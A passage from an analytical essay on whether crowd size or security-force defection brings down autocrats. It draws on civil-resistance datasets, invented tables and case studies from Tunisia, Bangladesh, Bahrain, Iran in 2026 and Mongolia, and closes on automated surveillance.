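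Closer to the tipping point, neither constraint binds more than the other in any useful sense, because a tiny change in either can make the revolt succeed. If b is 0.079, turnout settles at 0.395 and the ruler survives. He falls if b rises to 0.081, or if enforcers begin to refuse at a turnout of 0.39.

Tyson and Smith's model allows a similar comparison when it has only one outcome. In the simple version with private information, reducing the cost of rebelling, Cᵣ, by 0.1 raises θ\* by 0.1, while raising the cost of supporting the ruler, Cₐ, by 0.1 raises θ\* by 0.1λ. The adherents' costs therefore matter more than the citizens' if λ is above 1, and less if it is below 1. This agrees with their finding that rulers should rely on repression when adherents are relatively unimportant and on buying support when they are very important. When the same regime could stand or fall depending on what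 people expect, a change in expectations can matter more than a small change in either cost.

The question is also easier to answer if one of the links is missing. If soldiers will obey no matter how large the crowd gets, helping citizens coordinate cannot bring down a ruler the soldiers are strong enough to protect. If citizens know nothing about the soldiers' mood, a change in that mood cannot bring them into the streets, and the two chances can be compared separately, as in the invented country. If both links are strong, we would need to know how close the country is to its tipping point, which is hard to judge from quiet streets.

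## Separating protest size from defection in the data

It is hard to tell how close a country is to a revolt when no one is protesting, so political scientists have mostly studied campaigns that did take place. They record how many people took part, whether soldiers or police changed sides, and whether the ruler fell. Even with many such records, it may be hard to calculate whether protest size or defection matters more.

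### Campaigns since 1900

The best-known comparison is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth 2008), which covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, including anti-colonial and secessionist movements as well as attempts to remove a ruler. Fifty-three per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones.

*Why Civil Resistance Works*, Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book, explains the gap mainly by participation. More people are able and willing to join a nonviolent campaign than a violent one, and a large campaign disrupts more of public life and wins over more of the ruler's supporters, including some in the military. According to a summary of the book, security forces defected in 60 per cent of the larger nonviolent campaigns. In this account, size and defection are steps in the same process, so they need not be competing explanations.

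This work is often quoted as showing that defection by the security forces makes a nonviolent campaign 46 times more likely to succeed. The figure makes more sense as a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A rise in the chance of success from 29 to 95 per cent multiplies the odds by roughly 46, but the chance itself only by about three. A 46-fold difference in the probability of success is hard to believe. Even if every campaign with defections had won, only about 2 per cent of the others could have won. For 53 per cent of all nonviolent campaigns to succeed, more than half would then have needed defections.

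### The 3.5 per cent claim

Another famous figure concerns only the size of protests. Robson (2019), in *The '3.5% rule'*, reported for BBC Future that nonviolent protests had never failed to bring about change when they involved at least 3.5 per cent of the population, or 350,000 people in a country of 10 million.

Erica Chenoweth, whose research the claim came from, qualified it a year later in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*. Bahrain's 2011 uprising drew more than 6 per cent of the population at its peak and was still defeated, while most of the nonviolent movements that succeeded never reached 3.5 per cent. Chenoweth calls the figure a description of past campaigns and warns that reaching it without building wider public support does not guarantee success. Chenoweth adds, in a passage quoted by the activist website Commons Library, that the people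 in the street are usually "the tip of the iceberg".

Even an unbroken record of wins would have been weaker evidence than it sounds, because such large campaigns are rare. If twenty campaigns reached the threshold and each had only an 86 per cent chance of winning, all twenty would still win about one time in twenty.

The figure also depends on peak participation, and a crowd may peak because the ruler is already falling. In Kuran's bandwagon model, the last people to join are those who waited until it was safe. If a third of the crowd came out only after the army had declared for the opposition, a researcher who knew only the peak would count them as a cause of the victory when they were a result of it.

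### A hundred invented campaigns

Suppose a researcher has records of 100 campaigns, half of them large and half small.

| Campaigns | Number | Won | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, with defection | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| Large, without defection | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| Small, with defection | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Small, without defection | 45 | 5 | 11% |

Large campaigns succeeded in 25 of 50 cases (50 per cent) and small ones in 9 of 50 (18 per cent). But large and small campaigns did equally well when there was defection, and the gap between them was only 9 percentage points when there was none. Defection adds at least 60 points to the success rate of both large and small campaigns.

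A regression estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. In a regression that included both protest size and defection, defection would look decisive and size almost irrelevant. Yet defection occurred in half of the large campaigns but only a tenth of the small ones. If the crowds caused those defections, holding defection fixed removes most of the effect of size. Similarly, comparing only people with equally damaged livers would hide much of the effect of heavy drinking on lifespan.

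On that assumption, a large campaign that had defections only as often as a small one would win 26 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26). So 8 of the 32 percentage points that size adds have nothing to do with defection, and the other 24 come from defections being more common in large campaigns.

But the same table could come from a country where the soldiers moved first, and people perhaps came out because they heard the troops were wavering. In that case, holding defection fixed is right, and protest size has little effect. A lost war or an empty treasury could also have produced both the crowds and the defections, and then even defection may matter less than the table suggests. We can't tell from the four rows which of these happened, and adding another thousand campaigns in the same proportions wouldn't help.

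Looking only at successful campaigns makes it even harder to separate the effects of protest size and defection. Of the 34 successful campaigns in the table, 25 were large and 24 saw defection, so either could appear to explain success. Rasler and colleagues' thirty-six successful revolts present the same problem, because the military permitted most of them but most probably had large crowds too.

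### Late defections and missing protests

The table treats every defection as if it came before the outcome, but generals often declare for the people after the ruler has decided to leave. Suppose that in four of the ten victories without defection, the army changed sides on the last day, after the ruler had agreed to go, and the researcher recorded this as a defection. Campaigns with defection would then have won 28 times out of 34, and those without it 6 times out of 66. The odds of success would be 47 times as high with defection as without it, up from 24 times in the original table, even though the four late defections had no effect on the outcomes.

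The opposite error, missing a defection that did happen, is just as likely, because quiet refusal often leaves no record. A campaign that won because enforcers quietly refused orders is then recorded as a victory without defection.

Campaigns are also difficult to classify because many involve both peaceful marches and violence. *Only a Moment in Time?* (Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that reclassifying even a few campaigns can change conclusions about success rates. Failed nonviolent campaigns that never made the news are also easier to overlook than failed civil wars, and omitting them would make nonviolence look more successful than it was.

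The most serious gap is still the lack of data on protests that never formed, which the coordination view is mainly about. Several of these studies use data that include a nonviolent campaign only if it had at least 1,000 participants. Comparing small and large campaigns therefore shows only what happens after people have solved much of the coordination problem.

### Many protests in one week

Some researchers have looked for better measures of protest size than peak participation. In *The Physics of Dissent and the Effects of Movement Momentum*, Chenoweth and Belgioioso use the physics formula for momentum, mass times velocity. Mass is the number of participants per thousand inhabitants, and velocity is the number of protest events in the previous week. A protest by 1 per cent of the population after a week with 20 events has a momentum of 10 × 20 = 200, the same as a protest by half a per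 cent after a week with 40 events.

They applied this to daily data from African countries between 1990 and 2014. The estimated chance that a leader would lose power irregularly, meaning in breach of the country's rules, rose with momentum, more than tripling from the lowest level to the highest. In weeks with 28 events (the median) or fewer, the chance did not rise, however large the crowds were.

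These estimates rest on only 24 departures, and most of the clear effects appear at extremes that few movements reach. In two of the three versions that left out riots, the relationship was no longer statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Chenoweth and Belgioioso also say that they found a correlation and can't show that momentum caused any of the departures.

They list who was mainly responsible for each of the 24 departures. It was the military in nineteen cases, the police in one (Tunisia in 2011), civilian members of the government in two and rebels in one. For the remaining case, Ivory Coast in 2000, they give popular protest as the mechanism and list the main agent as unknown.

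Much of this apparently strong support for the enforcer view follows from the choice of cases. Soldiers are best able to remove a leader outside the rules, so a list of irregular departures will consist mostly of removals by soldiers. In Burkina Faso, for example, huge crowds forced out President Blaise Compaoré in October 2014 after 27 years in power, but he isn't on the list, presumably because he resigned. The list instead has General Honoré Traoré, who claimed power after him and lost it to other officers a day later.

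### A simulated uprising

*A dynamic model of nonviolent resistance strategy* (Chenoweth, Hocking and Marks, 2022) simulates campaigns, since real ones can't be rerun with a different strategy, to examine why some small movements win and some huge ones lose. It cites Mongolia's democracy movement of 1989–90, which succeeded with less than 1 per cent of the population, and Iraq's 1991 uprising against Saddam Hussein, which failed even though over 8 per cent reportedly took part. Many of the Iraqi rebels were armed, though, so their defeat is weak evidence about peaceful crowds.

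Their model places simulated people on a 40-by-40 grid, where each person reacts only to what happens within four squares. Civilians join the resistance when their grievances, multiplied by the pressure from protesting neighbours, exceed the risk of arrest plus a fixed threshold. Police arrest or kill protesters, and each killing slightly reduces the government's legitimacy. The grid also includes "pillars", the political, economic and social elites whose cooperation the regime needs. A pillar defects when the share of protesters around it passes its own threshold, and the resistance wins when enough pillars have defected.

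Chenoweth and colleagues then compared ways for activists to move around the grid. When activists wandered at random, the resistance won 48 per cent of the time. It won 68 per cent of the time when they moved towards the nearest pillar, and 88 per cent when they sought out the least loyal pillar within reach. The gain was greatest for small movements. For those that peaked at 0.1 per cent of the population, the success rate rose from about 20 to 85 per cent. For very large movements the choice made little difference, because people were already protesting next to most pillars.

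The model can't be used to rank the importance of protest size and defection, because it defines victory as defection by the regime's pillars. Those pillars are institutions such as banks and business associations, not soldiers. The simulated police can defect too, but their defection doesn't count towards victory. Evidence about banks or business associations dropping the ruler is poor evidence about battalions refusing to fire.

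The model's resemblance to history also doesn't test it, because Chenoweth and colleagues adjusted the model until its results resembled those of 110 nonviolent campaigns from 1945 to 2014. They varied the share of pillars needed for victory from run to run to get a closer match. The simulations still suggest that a small crowd can make up for its size by where it gathers, at least if activists know whose loyalty is weak. The researchers concede that activists often won't know this.

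### Making a country too costly to rule

A crowd might also win even if no soldier refuses an order. La Boétie thought a tyrant would fall if people stopped serving him, and Gleditsch and colleagues build on a modern version of this idea. People can refuse to pay taxes, go on strike or ignore the law until governing is no longer worthwhile.

A general strike can cause soldiers to defect by cutting off the money that pays them. Suppose a ruler takes in 100 million dollars a month and spends 80 million on soldiers, police and officials. A strike halves his income, leaving him 30 million short each month, so a reserve of 90 million lasts three months. He may foresee this and negotiate his departure while he can still pay everyone, in which case non-cooperation alone has beaten him. But if he stays until the money runs out and the unpaid soldiers go home, a researcher would record a defection,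 even though the strikers caused it.

Chenoweth and Belgioioso write that protests, consumer boycotts and foreign sanctions in South Africa in the 1980s and 1990s hurt business so much that white business leaders pressed the government to negotiate with the African National Congress. The case is hard to categorize because members of the elite changed their position, but the enforcers didn't have to.

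Gleditsch and colleagues studied how much protest endangers leaders by looking at every way they lost office between 1945 and 2006, including resignations. This broad measure matters because irregular departures fell from about a third of all departures in the 1970s to less than a tenth after the 1990s. It also let them compare leaders facing a campaign with leaders facing none, so the data include at least some years without a campaign.

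After controlling for factors such as term limits, economic growth and the leader's age, their estimates imply that a leader facing a nonviolent campaign lost office at about 2.2 times the rate of one facing no campaign, and a leader facing a violent campaign at about 1.5 times that rate. Each roughly tenfold increase in participation raised the rate of departure by about 32 per cent in nonviolent campaigns and 20 per cent in violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns also tend to be bigger, with a median of 100,000 participants compared with 4,000 fighters in armed conflicts.

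Gleditsch and colleagues take this as evidence that rulers depend on popular compliance more than on a monopoly of force. They point to Ne Win of Burma, who ruled through years of armed rebellion in the countryside and then resigned during the mostly peaceful uprising of 1988. But their data record only that leaders left. Citizens' non-cooperation could have driven leaders out directly or by turning officers and ministers against them, and the researchers acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish the two. A leader's departure also doesn't necessarily mean that the people won. In Burma, the army went on shooting protesters after Ne Win resigned and kept power for itself.

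In the invented table, ten campaigns won without any defection. If non-cooperation explains these wins, the campaigns should have included more strikes and boycotts than those that lost without defection, and the rulers should have been short of money or fuel. If the army instead quietly refused orders, the better evidence would be in its own records, such as orders that commanders delayed or never passed on.

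### Weaker results since the Arab Spring

Success rates for nonviolent campaigns have fallen sharply. Dahl, Gleditsch and their co-authors quote an earlier estimate by Chenoweth that 34 per cent succeeded after 2010, compared with more than 65 per cent in the 1990s. Harvard's Ash Center, which houses Chenoweth's research group, says movements demanding democracy have been losing in about 90 per cent of cases since 2010. The two figures presumably cover different campaigns or define success differently.

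Dahl and colleagues used data from 1900 to 2019 to test whether the decline was more than chance. They estimated how much more likely an undemocratic country was to become a democracy during a mass campaign for democracy, or in the two years after it, than at other times. The standard approach assumes this increase in likelihood was constant over the whole period, but they allowed it to change from year to year.

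The estimates show no detectable effect for most of the twentieth century. An effect appeared in the early 1980s, peaked just before 2000 and faded by the mid-2010s. The peak is unlikely to be due to random error, because more than 20 of the successful campaigns would have to have failed before it noticeably flattened. The decline is less certain, because much of it would disappear if about ten of the failures after 2010 had ended in democracy.

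Democracy is a demanding measure of a revolt's success, however, because a revolt can remove a ruler and produce another dictator. The pattern was different for leaders losing office. Mass campaigns made this more likely for most of the twentieth century, and the effect became undetectable only around 2010. Coup attempts had also been more common during mass campaigns, but that link faded earlier, by the mid-1990s. So rulers since the Arab Spring seem to have withstood crowds better than their predecessors did.

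This favours the enforcer view, at least for countries where crowds do form. Protest remained frequent after 2010. The average campaign shrank during the years when campaigns were most effective and grew again when they were failing. We'd expect the opposite if the main obstacle had been a lack of people in the street. Dahl and colleagues suggest that members of the ruling group now have less reason to desert, because rulers monitor potential challengers better and reward loyalty more effectively. They also point to foreign support. China has given some governments money and diplomatic backing without asking for democracy, and Western governments have often preferred stability.

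This is an argument by elimination, though, and nobody has shown directly that soldiers refused orders less often. The most detailed data on security-force disloyalty stop in 2013, so they miss most of the 2010s. Violence doesn't seem to explain the change, since undemocratic countries with mass campaigns in the 2010s had less physical repression on average than those without. But these national averages may hide what troops did to a particular crowd.

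The measure of size also has a weakness, which is that it ignores population. It sorts campaigns into brackets by the number of participants, with everything over a million in the top one. A crowd of 200,000 is 2 per cent of a country of 10 million, but only 1 per cent once the population has doubled. Chenoweth's explanation, that recent movements mobilise a smaller share of the population, could therefore be right even if the crowds themselves have grown.

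Crowds may also have become less informative. When calling a march took months of secret work, a crowd of 100,000 showed officers that the opposition was organised and determined. A crowd of the same size may be much weaker evidence of this when it gathers after a week of posts on social media. On this account, easier coordination increases protest but weakens its effect, and soldiers stay loyal because the crowd no longer persuades them. Dahl and colleagues object that social media can't explain why protest rarely led to democracy before the 1980s. That is true, but the two periods needn't have the same cause, and for the removal of leaders only the recent change needs explaining.

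### A design that could separate them

Separating protest size from defection would require one event that changes only the crowd and another that changes only the soldiers, both in the same set of protests, and events of either kind are rare.

Suppose activists call protests in 200 towns for the same day. A year earlier, the army drew lots to decide which towns would get locally recruited conscripts and which would get troops from far away, and the townspeople don't know which they have. On the day, it rains in about half of the towns in each group. Rain keeps people at home, and the lottery determines how reluctant the soldiers are to shoot. Researchers record whether protesters hold the main square at midnight in every town, including those where nobody turned up.

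If dry weather raised the share of squares that protesters held from 10 to 40 per cent where the soldiers were local, but only from 10 to 12 per cent where they were outsiders, crowds would be winning almost entirely through their effect on soldiers who might refuse orders. If the share rose from 10 to 40 per cent with both groups of soldiers, crowds would be winning in some other way, perhaps by sheer numbers. If local soldiers gave up 40 per cent of squares even in the rain, a large crowd would hardly be necessary.

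The timing of each event would matter as much as the lottery. Someone who didn't know how the day ended would have to record, hour by hour, when the crowd grew and when soldiers stopped obeying, including those who merely arrived late. This record would distinguish late defections from early ones. A second set of towns, where everyone knew which troops were in the barracks, would show how much people's expectations of the soldiers affect turnout.

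Real armies rarely post troops by lottery, and a ruler would move his most reliable units as soon as trouble started. Rain also slows trucks and makes soldiers miserable. Even a perfect version of the study would measure only who holds a square, and a ruler can lose many squares without losing the capital. It would also miss non-cooperation, which takes weeks and may leave the squares empty. To study non-cooperation, researchers would have to track tax receipts, fuel stocks and soldiers' pay through a long strike, and find out whether the ruler gave up before or after the first unit refused orders.

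## Six uprisings compared

Rulers do not assign troops at random, so researchers have to rely on comparing real uprisings. The table classifies them by whether turnout was large and whether the enforcers obeyed. Turnout counts as large if crowds filled the main streets and the police alone could not clear them. A fixed share of the population would be a more exact test but gives odd results. The several hundred thousand people who marched on Dhaka in August 2024 were well under 1 per cent of Bangladesh's population, yet they overwhelmed the capital.

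| Uprising | Turnout at its peak | Orders and response | Deaths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia, December 2010 to January 2011 | Tens of thousands in the capital | Police fired; the army did not defend the president | About 340 | President fled |
| Bangladesh, July to August 2024 | Hundreds of thousands | Police fired; the army finally refused to enforce a curfew | Up to 1,400 | Prime minister fled |
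| Madagascar, September to October 2025 | Thousands, perhaps tens of thousands | Police and gendarmes fired; an army unit joined the protesters | At least 22 | President fled; a colonel took over |
| Bahrain, February to March 2011 | Up to 7 per cent of the population | Police and army obeyed; Gulf troops arrived | About 35 by mid-April | Monarchy survived |
| Iran, December 2025 to January 2026 | Reportedly millions | The main forces obeyed | Officially 3,117; other counts reach 7,007 | Government survived |
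| Mongolia, December 1989 to March 1990 | Under 1 per cent, on the usual estimate | Leaders gave no order to fire | None reported | Party leadership resigned |

### Tunisia, Bangladesh and Madagascar

On 17 December 2010, a Tunisian street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire after officials confiscated his goods. Protests spread from his poor inland town to the rest of the country, and police killed dozens of people. On 14 January 2011, tens of thousands gathered outside the interior ministry in Tunis. President Zine al-Abidine Ben Ali, who had ruled for 23 years, flew to Saudi Arabia that evening.

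*Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer 2018) describes smiling soldiers climbing out of their armoured vehicles to be photographed with demonstrators. A story soon spread that the army chief had refused an order to shoot, but no good evidence of such an order has emerged. The police were less united than they looked. On the last afternoon, the head of their anti-terrorism unit held members of the president's family at the airport on his own initiative.

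A loyal army could probably have cleared central Tunis that day, but this might not have saved Ben Ali for long, because the earlier killings had brought more people out. A smaller crowd would almost certainly have saved him. In 2008, protests in the mining region of Gafsa went on for about six months without spreading, and the authorities suppressed them.

In Bangladesh, students began protesting in July 2024 against a rule reserving 30 per cent of government jobs for the descendants of independence fighters. Police and armed supporters of the ruling party attacked them. The government then cut the internet, imposed a curfew and sent in soldiers, some of whom also fired. These measures quietened the protests for about a week, but the killings had turned a dispute about jobs into a demand that the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, resign.

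About 90 people died on 4 August alone. Reuters reported that the army chief, a relative of Hasina by marriage, met his generals that night and they decided that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a new curfew. The next day the crowds reached the centre of Dhaka and Hasina fled to India. UN investigators later estimated that up to 1,400 people had died, most of them shot by the security forces.

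If the army had obeyed on 5 August, Hasina might well have survived, at least for a while, since the July curfew had worked. But the generals were responding to the size of the protests and the number of people they would have had to kill. If the crowd had been small, they would not have had to decide whether to carry out killings on that scale.

Madagascar fits this group less neatly. Protests over water and power cuts began on 25 September 2025 and drew thousands of mostly young people, in a country of more than 30 million. The UN counted at least 22 deaths in the first days, a figure the government disputed. On 11 October, soldiers from CAPSAT, an army unit, urged other troops to refuse orders to shoot and escorted protesters to the capital's central square. President Andry Rajoelina left the country, and on 14 October a CAPSAT colonel, Michael Randrianirina, announced that he was taking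 power.

Police and gendarmes had contained the protests for two weeks, so without the mutiny Rajoelina would probably have stayed in power. It is harder to judge whether the soldiers would have mutinied without the protests. Their unit had helped Rajoelina take power in 2009, so they might have found another occasion to remove him.

In both Tunisia and Bangladesh, the police obeyed and killed many people, but the ruler still fell when the army would not take over from them. Croissant and colleagues call military force a dictator's last line of defence. In these cases, the second question is mainly about the strongest force the ruler has left rather than enforcers in general.

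### Bahrain

Bahrain's protests began on 14 February 2011. Three days later, police cleared a camp at the Pearl Roundabout in the capital, killing several people, and the next day soldiers fired on marchers. The crown prince then ordered the troops to withdraw, and the protesters returned. By the highest estimates, 7 per cent of Bahrain's residents joined the largest march. About half the residents were foreigners, so the share of citizens was probably twice as high.

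On 14 March, about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 police from the United Arab Emirates entered Bahrain. The king declared a state of emergency the next day, and Bahraini forces cleared the roundabout on 16 March. An independent commission attributed 35 deaths to the unrest up to mid-April, including five members of the security forces. The Gulf troops mostly guarded important sites, which freed Bahraini units for the crackdown.

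Most of the protesters were Shia, while the Sunni royal family had filled the army with Sunnis, many of them from abroad. Croissant and colleagues found seventeen uprisings in which a ruler had picked his officers or soldiers by ethnic, religious or regional background, and the armed forces cracked down in eleven of them.

A larger crowd probably would not have changed the result in Bahrain, since few uprisings anywhere have drawn such a large share of a country's citizens. The uprising might have failed even if the Bahraini army had refused orders, because Saudi Arabia could have sent many more soldiers across the causeway between the two countries.

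### Iran's protests and the killings of January 2026

By the end of 2025, Iran's currency had lost 84 per cent of its value against the dollar and food prices had risen by 72 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *The 48 Hours When Iran’s Future Hung in the Balance*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation. Protests began on 28 December and soon spread to all 31 provinces. President Masoud Pezeshkian at first said the government should listen, but on 3 January the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, urged that "rioters be put in their place". By then, security forces had killed at least 28 people, according to a human rights organisation cited in the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026).

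On 6 January, Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last Shah, called on Iranians to come out at exactly 8 p.m. on 8 and 9 January. Like Leipzig's Mondays, this gave everyone the same time without local organisers, but it also gave the government two days to prepare. Two former members of the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the Islamic Republic and operates alongside the regular army, described a four-stage protocol to the Journal. At the fourth stage, the authorities block communications, allow military weapons and put the Guards in charge. Iran's leaders had resisted using the fourth stage widely in earlier protests, but they did use it widely after Pahlavi's call. By the morning of 8 January, their forces were on bridges, on rooftops and in the main squares.

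The UN mission wrote that "millions" took to the streets that night. No reliable count exists, but in a country of about 90 million people, two million would be just over 2 per cent. Many of the protesters had never protested before. The government cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines, and soon afterwards its forces opened fire in many cities at about the same time. Witnesses in Tehran, Karaj and Fardis saw them use shotguns, rifles and heavy machine guns. The commander of the police special forces later claimed that his men had fired no guns at protesters.

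On 9 January, Iran's National Security Council reportedly ordered the security forces to crack down "without any restraint". The shooting had started the night before, so the forces must already have had orders, or at least permission.

Some protesters attacked police stations, banks and state television buildings, and at least 200 members of the security forces died. This may have made their colleagues more willing to shoot, but it does not explain most of the killing. A later UN report found that security forces had repeatedly fired on people who posed no imminent threat, and witnesses described shots from behind at people apparently fleeing. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *UN* (2026) summarises these findings.

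People still came out on the second night despite the blackout, which may even have increased turnout. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *أكثر من 4200 قتيل في قمع احتجاجات يناير بإيران*, Iran Human Rights collected testimony that many who came out on 9 January did not know how many people had died the night before. Had they known, they might have stayed away, or come out even angrier.

### How many people died

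The government says that 3,117 people died, including members of the security forces, and blames terrorists backed by the United States and Israel. Iran Human Rights has verified the identities of more than 4,200 victims. Of the deaths it could date, 91 per cent, or 3,356, occurred on 8 and 9 January. It also found 27 names on provincial lists that were missing from the list published by the president's office. The US-based Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA) counts 7,007 dead, including 6,488 protesters. Both organisations call their figures minimums, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *US-Israeli war created ‘horrific’ situation for Iranians*.

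Other estimates are much higher. *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026* gives a range of about 12,000 to 20,000 for mid-January, and some organisations have claimed more than 30,000. The bulletin also cites a human rights news agency, presumably HRANA, which by 28 January had confirmed 6,221 deaths and was investigating another 17,091. The agency's confirmed total has since grown by fewer than 800. This is only weak evidence against the highest estimates, because Iran has pressured families to stay silent and has not let outsiders see its burial records. The UN mission has not settled on a number, but it has strong grounds to believe that the true toll is significantly higher than the official one.

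### Warnings and reports of refusal

On 9 January, the Guards' intelligence organisation threatened to try members of the armed forces for any "defiance, desertion, or disobedience". It later deleted the passage, according to FDD's Long War Journal's *Tehran regime fears defections as Iran’s nationwide movement defies containment* (2026). The journal, which belongs to a hawkish American think tank, suggests that officials feared causing a panic. This is plausible, because a soldier who reads such a threat learns that his commanders expect some of his comrades to disobey, and that his comrades have read it too. Secret orders to commanders would avoid this problem, and the Guards sent some, according to unconfirmed reports.

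The threat alone is poor evidence that many soldiers were refusing, since armies routinely punish disobedience. Few individual cases have come to light:

- Seyed Kazem Nazari, a police officer in the north-eastern city of Bojnord, reportedly blocked the entrance of his station with a police van on 8 January so that forces could not leave. The authorities arrested him when he came back to work the next day, and a court gave him 13 months in prison, according to Hengaw's *Seyed Kazem Nazari jailed for refusing to participate in protest crackdown* (2026).
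- A soldier named Javid Khales received a death sentence for refusing to fire on protesters, as Fox News reported on the word of a single human rights group. The UK Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2026) mentions one death sentence for refusing an order during nationwide unrest. This may well be the same case, so it is not necessarily a second confirmation.
- A member of the Guards said through an intermediary that he had stopped reporting for work because the violence had shocked him. Ynetnews' *Cracks behind the uniforms* published his account, which nobody has confirmed.

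Even if all three accounts are true, they involve only three men, and the Guards alone have an estimated 290,000 members. Quiet shirking may have been much more common, but it didn't stop the killing. The regular army has no official role in suppressing protests, but it guarded important sites, which freed the Guards to confront the crowds.

Pahlavi had claimed that 50,000 members of the security forces were loyal to him, many of whom had made contact through a secure channel for people who wanted to change sides. He had an obvious reason to give a high number. But even 50,000 real sympathisers could have behaved like troops loyal to the regime, since each would have told Pahlavi in private and known nothing about the others.

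The crowds shrank sharply within days. The bulletin that gave the early death tolls recorded only one protest between 14 and 28 January. One organisation estimated that the authorities had arrested more than 50,000 people by mid-February. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February and killed Khamenei, and harder-line figures took over. Two weeks into the war, the Guards promised "a stronger blow than on January 8" if protests returned, according to Arab News' *Iran Guards vow ‘stronger’ response than in January if new protests erupt* (2026). By November, Iran had executed at least 39 people over the January protests, and pick-up trucks with machine guns were patrolling the streets.

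More protesters might have stretched the security forces further, but people had already come out in more than 200 cities and in some places surrounded government buildings. Even with the same crowds, the result seems much more likely to have changed if several Guard units in Tehran had refused orders.

### Obedience in forty uprisings

Three of the five large uprisings brought down the ruler, and in each of them the army or an important part of it refused orders. The government survived the other two, where the armed forces obeyed. Tiananmen in 1989 fits the same pattern. Turnout cannot explain the difference, because all five uprisings drew crowds.

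The pattern is weaker in a larger set of cases. Croissant and colleagues found forty mostly peaceful uprisings against autocrats between 1946 and 2014 in which the police had failed and the ruler turned to the military.

| Military's first response | Uprisings | Leader gone within a year | Democracy within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused to use large-scale force, or backed the protesters | 15 | 13 | 12 |
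| Staged a coup | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Used large-scale force | 19 | 12 | 5 |

Leaders usually fell even when the military cracked down. This is partly an effect of the table, which records only the military's first response, and soldiers who obey at first may later stop. In Venezuela in 1958, for example, part of the armed forces attacked the protesters, but mutinies followed and the dictator fled. In other cases, colleagues removed the leader but the regime survived, as in communist Poland in 1970.

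A leader's departure can also have little to do with the protests. By the table's measure, Iran in 2026 would count as an uprising that the military repressed and whose leader was gone within a year, although foreign bombs killed Khamenei. The government's survival is the better measure there, and by that measure the crackdown succeeded.

Resembling the soldiers does not seem to help protesters much either. In fifteen of the nineteen uprisings that armies repressed, the movement was diverse and similar in composition to the military. Iran's crowds in January also came from every social class. An army's past may matter more. In fourteen of the nineteen uprisings, the army had a record of serious human rights abuses and so had more to fear from a new government.

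### Mongolia

Mongolia's democracy movement began on 10 December 1989 with a demonstration of about 200 people in the capital, Ulaanbaatar. Weekly rallies followed. On 7 March 1990, ten activists began a hunger strike in the main square, and two days later the whole Politburo resigned. By most accounts the party leader, Jambyn Batmönkh, had rejected proposals to use force. The ruling party allowed opposition parties and then won the country's first free election that July.

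The estimate that under 1 per cent of Mongolia's population took part may be too low. Some accounts put a rally on 4 March at 90,000 people, over 4 per cent of a population of about two million. If those accounts are right, Mongolia belongs with the large uprisings.

On either figure, the leaders chose not to test the soldiers' obedience. If they had ordered the soldiers to fire and the soldiers had obeyed, the movement would probably have lost, as the Chinese students had nine months earlier. More protesters would have made little difference, since the leaders gave way to the protesters who did turn out. The leaders' unwillingness to kill as Soviet support was disappearing seems to have mattered most, and neither of the two sorting questions covers that.

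### Years with empty streets

These comparisons all leave out the years when discontented people stayed at home. Ben Ali ruled Tunisia from 1987, and there is little reason to think that his small, neglected army was much more loyal to him in 2005 than in 2011. If its generals had secretly decided in 2005 never to fire on civilians, he would have stayed in power, because nobody was marching on his ministries. The army looks decisive when Tunisia is compared with Bahrain in 2011, but comparing Tunisia in 2011 with Tunisia in 2005 points to the crowd instead.

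The forty uprisings give a rough idea of how rare such crowds are. If an average of 65 countries were autocracies from 1946 to 2014, they had about 4,500 years of autocratic rule between them, with one such uprising for every 112 of those years. The chance of one in a given autocracy was therefore about 0.009 a year. The military refused or staged a coup in 21 of the 40, a chance of about 0.53. If these were the two probabilities in the invented country, raising the chance of a large turnout by one percentage point would increase the chance of success almost sixty times as much as raising the chance of refusal by one point.

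But that calculation assumes that armies that never faced a crowd are as likely to refuse as armies that did. People are more likely to turn out where they expect soldiers to hesitate, so the armies that never faced a crowd are probably more loyal on average. If their chance of refusing were 0.02, the advantage of turnout would fall from nearly sixty times to about two times.

Some people also stay home because soldiers obeyed orders to put down earlier protests. Iran has had discontented citizens but few protests since mid-January 2026, much as Hong Kong has since 2020. War may have kept some Iranians at home, and the blackout and mass arrests made organising harder. But Iranians had agreed on a date and an hour in January without much difficulty, and they now know what happened to the people who turned up.

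## Automated surveillance and its effect on coordination

Reza Pahlavi publicly announced the date and hour for Iranians to protest, so the police knew them too. Organisers who want to surprise the police have to plan in private, among people they trust. To discover those plans, a government has to watch faces, trace friendships and read messages. Romania had hundreds of thousands of informers to find such plans in 1989, but software can now do much of this work. These three kinds of surveillance affect coordination in different ways.

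| What the software does | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|
| Identifies faces in a crowd | The cost of joining |
| Maps who knows whom | Who is still free to pass plans between groups |
| Ranks likely organisers | Thresholds, because police can detain the people with the lowest ones |
| Reads messages at scale | Beliefs about others, because honest talk becomes risky |
| Writes comments and posts | Beliefs about others, because nobody knows how many of the opinions are real |

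A large crowd protects marchers less if police can identify them afterwards. Suppose 10,000 people march and police can make 100 arrests a day. Each marcher's risk of arrest that day is 1 per cent. If cameras record every face and police keep making 100 arrests a day for another thirty days, the risk rises to 31 per cent. People then need to see a larger crowd before they will join, and the increase is probably greatest for those who were counting on safety in numbers.

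A network map can show police that students at two universities know each other only through one woman. If they detain her before a march, they separate the two groups, even if she has never made a speech. Ranking software uses such data to estimate who would be the first to protest. An accurate ranking would expose even people who had only thought about organising a protest.

Automated surveillance of messages affects even people who have made no plans to revolt. Anna and Boris would each march if the other did, but each believes the other is loyal to the government. A friend could correct this by writing to both of them together. If he suspects that software reads every message, he may never write, and neither will learn that the other is willing to march.

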